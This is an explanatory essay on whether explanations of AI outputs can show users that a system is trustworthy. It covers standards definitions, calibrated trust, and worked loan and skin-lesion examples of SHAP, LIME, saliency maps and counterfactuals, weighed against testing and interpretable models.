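# Whether explanations of AI outputs can show users that a system is trustworthy

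## Trustworthiness, trust and how AI outputs are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people intelligible reasons for an AI system's outputs. In the early 1970s, MYCIN, a research program that diagnosed blood infections, could already list which of its hand-written rules led to a diagnosis. Machine learning later replaced hand-written rules with models whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that nobody set by hand. A bank or a hospital can now run such a model without anyone there knowing why it scores one person higher than another.

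Much of the interest in XAI comes from the hope that doctors or recruiters could judge whether a system is trustworthy if they could see why it produced an output. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because they use "trust" to mean different things.

It also matters whose trust is at stake. When a bank buys loan-scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who reads the score is a user, and has to decide whether to go along with it. The applicant, who never touches the software but lives with the result, is an affected person, and has to decide what to do about the score.

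### Trustworthiness, transparency and explainability

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write technical standards together as ISO/IEC, set out their vocabulary for this subject in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*, a specification published in September 2025. Its March draft defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", wording that goes back to a 2020 technical report. A stakeholder is anyone who can influence a decision or be affected by it, or who believes they are affected.

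The expectations in that definition differ from person to person. The loan officer expects the score to predict who will repay, while the applicant may care more that it ignores his ethnicity. A system that happens to meet every expectation still falls short if nobody can check that it does. The definition doesn't specify who must be able to check. An auditor with the bank's records and a month to spare can verify things that a loan officer with one screen and ten minutes cannot.

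The draft adds a list of example characteristics: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Fairness is not among the examples, which is odd given how much of the public argument about AI concerns it. Other lists include it. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) identifies six requirements from the literature: fairness and non-discrimination; human oversight; transparency and explainability; robustness and accuracy; privacy and security; and accountability.

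An explanation of a loan refusal cannot address all of these properties. The loan officer cannot learn from it whether the server will be running tomorrow or whether an intruder can read the files. She might learn something about transparency, fairness (whether the system treats some groups worse without good reason), reliability (whether its outputs are consistently right) and accountability (whether someone answers for the outputs and can correct mistakes).

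The ISO/IEC definitions distinguish transparency from explainability, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". That information can cover performance, known limits, design choices, where the data came from and how people labelled it. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), catalogues such items. A provider could publish all of them without explaining any outputs, or attach an explanation to every output without disclosing the system's error rate.

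Explainability is the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The same printout may therefore make a system explainable to an engineer but not to a loan officer. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, reported an older, less demanding ISO definition, under which a system was explainable if it could express the important factors behind its results in a form that humans can understand. The newer wording focuses on whether people actually understand the reasons.

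The ISO/IEC draft allows an explanation to give two kinds of reasons. A rationale identifies what actually affected the decision, while a justification is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not it played any part. If a bank refuses an applicant because of his postcode and then cites his missed payments, its explanation may be a good justification, but it is not a rationale. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output, and they disagree about whether the common methods are faithful.

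### Trust, reliance and why more is not better

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is held by the person dealing with it. The engineers Lee and See gave one of the field's most cited definitions of trust in *Trust in automation* (2004). They describe it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is an act, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who delegates prediction to a medical system and accepts its predictions.

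People who trust a machine usually use it, but not always. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect use. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust just by counting how often people follow advice, or establish what people will do from a questionnaire about trust.

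Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that how far a person trusts a system should match what the system can do. Some of the cases they collect are accidents in which people trusted a system too much. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, and it ran aground. Distrust can also leave a useful system unused, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

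The amount of trust is the wrong target. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice on 100 loans and is right on 80. A loan officer who always follows it makes 80 right decisions. A second officer follows it only on the 80 cases where it is right and overrides it on the rest, so she makes 100 right decisions. A third also follows it on 80 cases but picks them at random. He can expect 64 right decisions from following the advice and 4 from overriding it, a total of 68, which is fewer than if he had always followed it. Yet the second and third officers rely on the tool equally often. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and overrides wrong advice, and following wrong advice is over-reliance.

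Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. A person has poor resolution if she trusts a mediocre system almost as much as an excellent one, even if her trust is about right on average. Specificity is high when someone trusts a system for one function or on one occasion but not on another. The second officer's perfect record depends on specificity, because she has to tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice case by case. People hope explanations will help them do this.

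A person can also trust a trustworthy system for a bad reason. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They test this by imagining the system made worse and asking whether trust would fall. If a user trusts a tool because its screen looks polished, making the tool less accurate without changing the screen would leave that trust intact. Polish and accuracy may well go together, because well-funded developers can afford both, but the trust is still unwarranted, even if the tool is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

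If an explanation would be just as convincing attached to a bad model as to a good one, the trust it produces is unwarranted. A good explanation will therefore sometimes lower trust, and Jacovi and colleagues count warranted distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explainable AI.

They also insist that users always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. "I trust it to be accurate" and "I trust it not to discriminate" are different contracts and need different evidence. Trusting a system to be accurate can itself involve more than one contract. For example, a credit model might be right only half the time but make most of its errors on one group of applicants. Once an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can sensibly trust the model on everyone else, because she can now anticipate when it will be wrong, even though its overall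 accuracy has not changed.

### A loan refusal, explained

The main kinds of explanation are easiest to see on a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the lender computes

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of pounds) − 3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and scores 5. One particular applicant earns £30,000, has missed three payments, scores −3 and gets a refusal.

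A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Here the thing to account for is the gap of 8 points between this applicant and the average one. For each input, multiply its weight in the formula by the applicant's distance from the average:

| | Average applicant | This applicant | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£10,000s) | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
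| Missed payments | 1 | 3 | +2 | −3 | −6 |
| Score | 5 | −3 | | | −8 |

He lost 2 points for income and 6 for missed payments, which together make up the whole gap. A loan officer would probably see this as a bar chart with a long bar for missed payments and a short one for income.

The numbers depend on the baseline. If the baseline is instead someone who also earns £30,000 but has never missed a payment, missed payments account for the whole gap, now 9 points, and income for none of it. Neither set of numbers is wrong, but an officer who doesn't know the baseline can't properly interpret "income: −2".

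A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the output to change. With two missed payments instead of three, this applicant would have scored 0 and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation, mainly for affected people, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. The same is true of this applicant, since an income of 4.5 with three missed payments also scores 0.

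So this refusal has at least two true counterfactuals, and someone has to choose which to show. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would flip the result. It is unclear whether one missed payment is a smaller change than £15,000 a year, and they concede that the smallest change may not be the most useful to hear. They suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person could change. Here that might favour the one about income, since the missed payment is in the past.

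The attribution and the counterfactual are local explanations because each concerns one output. The formula is a global explanation because it covers every applicant the lender scores. This model is interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow its rules or weights. An officer who has the formula can work out any attribution or counterfactual herself.

### Extending the idea to opaque models

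Most of the models that people worry about have no formula that anyone could read, so developers use post hoc explanations, which they compute by analysing a model after training.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple model around one case. LIME generates many copies of the case with some inputs removed at random, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies that most resemble the original more heavily and keeping only a handful of inputs so that a person can understand the result. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted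 towards that prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it.

A curve looks straight from close enough. Similarly, the opaque model may be complicated across the whole population but behave much like a simple sum for patients close to this one. If the model bends sharply even among close neighbours, no simple sum will fit well, and Ribeiro and colleagues propose measuring how good the fit is and telling the user.

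*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which generalises the calculation in the loan table. SHAP starts from the model's average output, introduces the applicant's actual inputs one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the output. The order makes no difference with the lender's formula, where income always changes the score by −2 and missed payments by −6. It does matter in more complicated models, because their inputs interact.

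Suppose the lender's formula also deducts a further 4 points from anyone who earns under £35,000 and has missed more than two payments. The applicant now scores −7, which is 12 points below the average applicant's 5. Whichever of those two inputs is added second triggers the new rule, so the extra 4-point loss is attributed to that input.

| Order | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −2 | −10 |
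| Missed payments first | −6 | −6 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −4 | −8 |

SHAP averages over all possible orders, so here the two inputs split the 4-point penalty evenly. This rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only SHAP meets three conditions. The numbers must sum exactly to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's share must never fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

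That is a strong result about arithmetic, but applying it in practice requires approximations and assumptions. Twenty inputs already have more than a million possible combinations, so software estimates the averages instead of computing them in full. The model also needs a value for each input that has not yet been added. The table used the average applicant's value, whereas SHAP averages over the values found in the data. A common shortcut treats the inputs as unrelated. Low incomes and missed payments may well go together in real life, in which case the software will run the model on combinations that few real applicants have.

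For images, an attribution is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave an early method that starts, like the loan example, with a weighted sum. If a model scored a picture by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network as a whole does not work this way, but for any given picture one can calculate how much the score for "dog", for example, would shift if a particular pixel changed slightly. The method calculates this for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, then colours the map by the size of each shift, ignoring its direction.

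This version of a saliency map measures the effect of a small change in each input, which corresponds to the weights, 2 and 3, in the lender's formula. The loan attributions, −2 and −6, instead measure each input's contribution compared with the average. Two heat maps on a radiologist's screen can therefore look alike but mean different things if different methods produced them.

Counterfactuals need the least adaptation, because software can submit altered applications to an opaque model until one succeeds, without examining the model's internal workings. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing those workings.

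Whichever method the bank chooses, the loan officer gets only a refusal with two bars beside it, or a refusal and a sentence about missed payments. This concerns one applicant on one day, but the bank would like her to use it to judge software that will score thousands of other people. What can she learn from it about whether the software's refusals are usually right, whether it treats different groups alike, whether the two bars show what the model really did, and whether anyone will take responsibility for its mistakes?

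## The case that explanations can show users a system is trustworthy

Supporters of explanations would answer that the loan officer can learn a lot from them. If a colleague had turned the applicant down, she would ask why, and a foolish answer would lower her opinion of the colleague. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appealed to the same habit when it announced draft principles for explainable AI in 2020, asking, "After all, why else would we trust AI's decisions?" Jonathon Phillips, an engineer who co-wrote the principles, said of high-stakes decisions that "no one wants machines to make them without an understanding of why", according to Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020).

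### What standards bodies expect explanations to do

ISO/IEC writes in its 2025 specification that the "overarching goal of explainability is to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Different people have narrower aims that serve this goal. Developers look for bugs, and providers may need explanations to demonstrate that they comply with the law. For users, explanations can uncover bias or unfairness, or show where these might come from, which helps them decide how far to rely on a system.

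ISO/IEC lists several other reasons users want explanations. They want reassurance that the system will not lead them to harm anyone, they want to be able to step in, and they may have to justify to someone else what they did on the system's advice. For example, a judge with a tool that scores defendants for bail might ask whether to use the tool at all in upcoming cases, or how reliable its score is for one particular defendant. An explanation of a single score seems much better suited to the second question.

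Explanations are meant to do something different for people affected by a system's decisions. ISO/IEC gives the example of a loan applicant, who will benefit most from an explanation limited to things he can understand and control. Such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. The applicant might be told that he would have got the loan with £15,000 more income, even though his missed payments lowered his score by three times as many points as his income did. That gives him something to aim for, but an explanation chosen for this purpose is poor evidence about the lender's software, so it does not fit well with the overarching goal of showing that a system is trustworthy.

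ISO/IEC also lists concrete objectives, including finding the causes of an incorrect decision and "strengthening the confidence in the system". These two can conflict when the cause is a serious flaw in the system.

All these objectives are subject to Annex C, which covers concerns and limitations. In the March draft, ISO/IEC's headings for the annex include confirmation bias, which could lead the loan officer to take the long bar for missed payments as proof of suspicions she already had, and over-interpretation, which could lead her to conclude from one chart that income never has much effect on the software's decisions. They also include excessive persuasion, as when a fluent explanation might win her over whether or not the refusal is sound, and information overload, as when she might stop reading if she gets forty bars instead of two. The annex is informative, which in ISO/IEC's usage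 means that it sets no requirements, so it doesn't oblige providers to check for these problems. *Beware of “Explanations” of AI* (2025) similarly warns that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions, privacy violations and manipulation, but grants that explanations "can be vital".

NIST's final principles address some of the same worries. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

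- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough.

Under the last principle, a program that identifies birds should decline to answer if someone gives it a photograph of an apple, or of a bird too blurred to identify. Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, since a system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer.

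Phillips and colleagues open with a story about one author's father, who had cancer. His oncologist described the disease, went through the options and answered his questions, and he trusted the treatment because he could understand the explanation. The story illustrates well why people want explanations. But he might also have trusted a useless treatment if an oncologist had explained it as patiently.

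The EU's expert group on AI treats explanation as one part of trustworthiness, whereas ISO/IEC treats it as a way of evaluating the whole. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out the group's seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Explaining decisions in a way that suits the person concerned comes under transparency, accuracy under robustness, and audits and redress under accountability.

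### What a user can learn from a reason

Probably the best argument for explanations is that users can catch a wrong output by seeing that the reason for it is wrong. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a dermatologist who consults a system that sorts images of skin lesions into cancer and no cancer. When they disagree about a patient, he is tempted to go with his own judgement, but he knows that the system is on average more accurate than doctors with his experience. He calls up a saliency map and sees that the pixels that contributed most to the system's classification are far from the lesion. They can hardly have anything to do with whether the lesion is cancerous, so he overrules the system.

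He needs to know about skin to do this, but not about machine learning. He also needs misplaced maps to be more common when the system is wrong. Suppose that the system is right about 80 lesions in 100, and that its maps fall like this:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the lesion | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Map off the lesion | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A doctor who always follows the system makes 80 right diagnoses out of 100. If he overrules it whenever the map is off the lesion, he loses 4 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, which brings the total to 86. A misplaced map is a strong reason to doubt the diagnosis, because the system is right in only 4 of those 14 cases (29%). A well-placed map raises the chance that the system is right only from 80% to 88%, since a system can use the right part of the image and still produce the wrong diagnosis.

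The benefit disappears if misplaced maps are equally common among right and wrong outputs. If one in ten of each had a misplaced map, the same doctor would discard 8 right answers to correct 2 wrong ones, leaving 74 right.

A bad reason in one case can also be evidence that the system may fail in others. If the bright pixels turn out to be a ruler that someone laid beside the lesion, the system may well go wrong on other photographs that contain rulers. Explanations could uncover bias in the same way, as ISO/IEC hopes, since a long bar for postcode in one refusal is a reason to check the others.

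People can also use reasons to challenge a decision. Suppose the applicant learns that he was refused because of three missed payments, and can prove that one of them was the bank's error. Under the lender's original formula, he now scores 0 and gets the loan. If they had seen only his score of −3, neither he nor the officer would have known which record to check. Such challenges work better against wrong facts than against wrong weights, because the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether a missed payment should lower his score by 3 points.

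Another argument is that trust based on reasons is better founded than trust based on habit. An officer may have followed the software for two years because her colleagues do and she has seen nothing go wrong. Her trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because she would probably keep trusting the software after an update that made it worse. An officer who reads the software's reasons has some chance of noticing the change. She can also read them on the day of the decision, whereas learning from outcomes is slow in lending, because a bad loan can take years to default and an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses never gets the chance to show that he would have repaid.

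### Aiming for trustworthiness instead of trust

Many researchers make a simpler claim, that explanations increase trust. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a dozen papers that assume some version of this, and argues that it does not hold in general. Some studies have found that explanations raise trust, but others have found no effect, and in one that the paper cites, too much information eroded trust. The paper suggests three reasons why explanations may not raise trust. Someone who already trusts a system completely cannot trust it more, an explanation may reveal a fault, and a person who cannot understand an explanation, or cannot use it to evaluate the system, has no reason to change her mind.

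Kästner and colleagues therefore want designers to aim first for trustworthiness, which they define in two parts. A system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if

1. it works properly in that context, and
2. that person would be justified in believing that it does.

The term "works properly" is deliberately vague, but it covers more than the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody specified fairness.

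The justification part of the definition specifies who must have grounds for the belief, which ISO/IEC's word "verifiable" leaves open. A cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist that understanding. It would not change how well the system detects cancer, but if the system already works, the explanation could make it trustworthy to her too on this definition.

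Kästner and colleagues have practical and moral reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. Designers can control how a system works and what justification they supply with it. They have much less control over trust, which also depends on a person's past experience, her attitude to technology and what people around her think. A racist system used in a courtroom is also likely to cause injustice whether or not the judge trusts it. And people who come to trust a system that works badly are likely to stop trusting it when it fails them.

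They acknowledge that the argument is theoretical. Whether a belief is justified is a question for epistemology, and they leave open which explanations justify a belief and under what conditions. A good test report might justify the oncologist's belief equally well. The argument therefore makes it plausible that explanations can justify belief, but it doesn't show that they are the best way to do so.

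### Whose trust explanations can justify

Ferrario and Loi set a stricter test. They adopt a view on which trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. Explanations then foster trust only if they justify the belief that the system is trustworthy, and this belief leads the user to check the system less. They describe four physicians who differ in their grounds for believing in a tool and in how closely they check it:

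| | Checks the tool little | Checks the tool closely |
|---|---|---|
| Has good grounds to believe in it | Trained physician who knows its error patterns | Careful physician who thinks it needs supervision |
| Lacks such grounds | Enthusiast who likes its interface | Sceptic who started the job days ago |

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a physician in checking a tool less. Engineers establish a tool's reliability by testing it, and an explanation does not measure reliability. Explanations may help engineers find and fix bugs, but the improved tool's test results are what justify trust. They think it would be a mistake to put more faith in an explainable model tested on limited data than in an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Reading an explanation is also a form of checking. A dermatologist who calls up a saliency map is monitoring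 the system closely, and so does not trust it in Ferrario and Loi's sense of the word.

That last point depends on their definition of trust. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold, a doctor can trust a tool and still check it. Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that successful checks might build trust over time. They reply that explanations can increase later trust only by leading to improvements in the tool, which tests must then confirm. They seem to dismiss the objection too quickly. A doctor who has looked at 200 maps and found hardly any misplaced has learned something about the tool even if nobody has improved it, although she would have learned more by finding out how many of the 200 diagnoses were right.

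Ferrario and Loi are much more hopeful about the patient's trust. A patient relies on the doctor and the tool together, which they call the AI-user dyad. Explanations can make this pair more reliable than the tool alone because the doctor catches some of the tool's errors, as in the table of 100 lesions, where the total rose from 80 to 86. The public can then trust AI partly because it trusts doctors not to trust AI completely. Patients can rarely see figures on how well a particular doctor works with a particular tool, so Ferrario and Loi suggest that explainability can stand in for those figures.

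This version of the case is easier to test because researchers can compare the decisions of doctors who see explanations with those of doctors who see only the outputs. Ferrario and Loi call for research of this kind. This version is also more modest than ISO/IEC's claim. The explanation helps the doctor decide when to overrule the tool, but it need not show her whether the tool is trustworthy overall.

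### What has to be true for the case to hold

Even the modest claim holds only if the explanation is faithful and relevant to the property the user wants to judge, and the user interprets it correctly.

If the bright pixels are not the ones that affected the system's output, the dermatologist may reject a correct diagnosis because of a flaw the system does not have. Phillips and colleagues similarly warn that when courts use an algorithm to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, an inaccurate account of how it reached its prediction could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

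A faithful heat map can help the dermatologist decide whether this diagnosis is right, but he cannot learn from it whether the system does worse on darker skin, or who will answer for a missed cancer. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, separates outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision, from process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governs the system across its design and deployment. Someone who wants to know who is responsible for a system probably needs a process-based explanation.

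Users can also misread an explanation that is both faithful and relevant. Some saliency maps ignore the direction of each pixel's effect, so a doctor who takes every bright pixel as evidence for cancer will sometimes be looking at evidence against it. Users also need background knowledge to judge an explanation. The dermatologist could see that the map was misplaced because he knew what a lesion looks like, but a loan officer may not know as clearly what would be a sensible reason for a credit score.

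It can be hard to make an explanation both faithful and easy to read. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who would describe a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague but simplify it for an undergraduate. When the lender added its extra penalty, the SHAP values came to −4 for income and −8 for missed payments. An officer can read those two numbers quickly, but she will probably assume that the applicant's income takes off 4 points whatever his payment record. With one fewer missed payment, it would have taken off only 2. She would know that only if the lender also explained the rule that links income to missed payments, and a real model may contain many such links.

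## The case for testing systems or using readable models instead

Some critics think users should rely on how well a system does in thorough tests instead of on explanations. A doctor would then trust a diagnostic tool for the same reason she trusts a drug. Other critics would give her a model simple enough to read, so that nobody needs to compute an explanation afterwards.

### Trusting a system because it has passed tests

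Much of the argument for testing comes from medicine. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should not use explanations to decide whether to accept a system's output for a particular patient. Cinà, Röber and colleagues disagree, but summarise their reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of one output is sensible, so she falls back on intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights a lesion, she may assume that the system has noticed the same irregular border she did, but the map would look the same if the system were responding to the lighting in that part of the photograph. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather developers test systems on many different populations and show that patients do better.

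Ghassemi also worries that explanations invite too much trust, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on her 2020 talk. People tend to over-trust a machine when they believe it can do something they can't or expect it to reduce a risk, and both are common in intensive care. In her research, medical experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much. So doctors who say they distrust AI may still follow its mistakes. Ghassemi thinks doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because its developers trained it on a different population.

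Rozario and Čevora (2023) make a similar case in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, drawing on their work as consultants. Some of their clients preferred the explanation to the model because it was simpler and confirmed what they already believed, even though the explanation predicted much less accurately. Others wrongly assumed that the inputs in the explanation caused the outcome. These are anecdotes without figures, but the mistakes are plausible.

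Rozario and Čevora conclude that only rigorous validation can establish how well a model performs and what biases it has. They also want transparency, so that people other than the developer can test the model. They say such outside testing is impossible without access to the training data, which seems too strong. A hospital could test a tool on its own past patients, provided it knew that the developer had not trained the tool on them.

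Both they and Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, compare AI systems with medicines. People have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Patients can trust a new drug because researchers have tested it in stages, in randomised trials, and keep monitoring it after release. *To explain or not to explain?* likewise reports the view that healthcare professionals care more about getting information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

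Comparing AI tools to drugs sets a high standard. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. An equivalent trial of a diagnostic tool would compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't have it, and would also detect any harm from doctors relying on it too much. Developers often test only the model, on cases held back from its training. Passing this kind of test alone doesn't justify trusting a tool as much as people trust a tested drug.

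### Five assumptions about explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI* is the broadest recent attack on explanations. It has 49 authors, including Ghassemi, and it concerns post hoc explanations that are meant to give users well-founded trust. The authors accept that such methods help developers find bugs. They attribute five false assumptions to the field:

- Explaining a model's inner workings is always necessary for trust, or always good for it.
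- AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
- People and AI systems both form knowledge largely by computing over data.
- AI systems can produce reliable knowledge without experts continually checking it.
- Explanations can calibrate users' trust.

Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is good evidence that explanations don't automatically calibrate trust. It doesn't show that they never can, and Afroogh and colleagues recommend making users stop to ask why a recommendation might be wrong.

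Few careful supporters of explanations believe that explanations are always necessary or always helpful. Kästner and colleagues, for example, defend explanations but deny that they generally raise trust. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of AI decisions depended on other things, such as how hard the task was and whether they could modify the output. But people can accept a system for bad reasons, so this research is weak evidence about whether explanations help to make trust warranted.

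The assumption that AI reasons like a person is more common among users than in explanation methods. A SHAP value of −8 for missed payments is the result of a calculation and does not imply that the lender's software thinks about debt as a loan officer does, but the officer may read it that way. Afroogh and colleagues describe pathologists who see a highlighted region and supply their own medical reason for it.

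The two assumptions about knowledge seem less relevant. Afroogh and colleagues argue that people learn mostly from one another, through teaching and peer review, so experts must keep checking what AI systems produce. That is a good argument for expert oversight, but a dermatologist already provides some oversight when they read a heat map and overrule the system.

They also offer a logical argument. Suppose an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation is complete and faithful, people can use it instead of the original and no longer need an explanation. If it isn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then perhaps a fourth, and so on forever.

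This argument fails for explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. The statement "With two missed payments he would have got the loan" can be exactly true of the lender's software without being able to replace it, and the bank can check the statement by submitting the altered application. An incomplete explanation also doesn't always need another explanation to back it up. The doctor in the earlier example of 100 lesions made fewer mistakes by watching for misplaced maps, although nobody had explained the maps to him.

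Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field test and certify AI systems, so that users can rely on them much as patients rely on doctors without understanding pharmacology. Their case is stronger for systems in which several AI agents work together and choose which tools to use and in what order. An explanation of one model's output would miss most of what such a system did, so they recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that apply while the system is running.

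### What test results leave out

The main objection to relying on tests is that an average says little about the case at hand. Suppose that developers test a skin-cancer system on 1,000 photographs, some of which include a ruler:

| | Photographs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Ruler | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A dermatologist who knows only the overall figure will be far too confident about a photograph with a ruler in it. The developers could publish separate figures for photographs with and without rulers, but only if they had thought of rulers. They also can't test every combination of features separately. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, so even a test on 10,000 photographs would average fewer than ten per combination.

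A system can also score well on tests by using a shortcut. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything in the patient's body. If sicker patients at one hospital tend to get portable X-rays, the shortcut will improve the network's score there but may fail elsewhere. Testing at other hospitals might expose the problem, but Rudin thinks a readable model or an explanation would have exposed it too.

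Cinà and colleagues reply that there is no need to choose between testing and explanation. Thorough testing should be the default, and whether a tool also needs explanations should depend on its purpose. A tool that speeds up image processing may not need them, but one that predicts complications might, so that doctors can evaluate the reasons for its predictions. Trials are also slow and expensive, often use unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Explanations could help developers discard a medically implausible model before they spend money on a trial.

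Cinà and colleagues also argue that Ghassemi's objection about individual patients applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. The inputs in health records have clear meanings, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor may well be able to judge whether that makes sense.

They reject the comparison with drugs, partly because medicine already demands more understanding for some tools than for others. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because they need to control the ways the machines can fail. This seems to support training users about a system's weaknesses more than explaining each output. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a drug's chemistry stays the same, while an AI system may be updated or used on cases of a disease absent from its training data. Ghassemi herself raised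 this danger in connection with pandemics. Old test results may then no longer apply, so someone has to keep testing the system.

### Using a model that people can read

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that people developed machine learning mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where good average performance is enough. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be unacceptable. Readable models also make errors, but people have a better chance of finding out why.

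Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the model's actual calculations. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second model that imitates it. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten. Users can't know which explanations are wrong, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanations nor the original model.

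That conclusion goes too far, because a diagnostic tool that is wrong in one case in ten can still be very useful. Software can also catch some bad explanations by checking whether the imitation gives the same output as the original in the case at hand.

A model built to imitate another and explain its outputs can give the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race could match the model's predictions well. It would then falsely explain a defendant's predicted arrest by the fact that he was black, even though the model did not use race.

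Readable models also have practical advantages. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Its score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see that they had to consider seriousness separately.

COMPAS also uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and each error is independent, about 73% of defendants' forms would contain at least one mistake. If the form had three entries, about 3% would.

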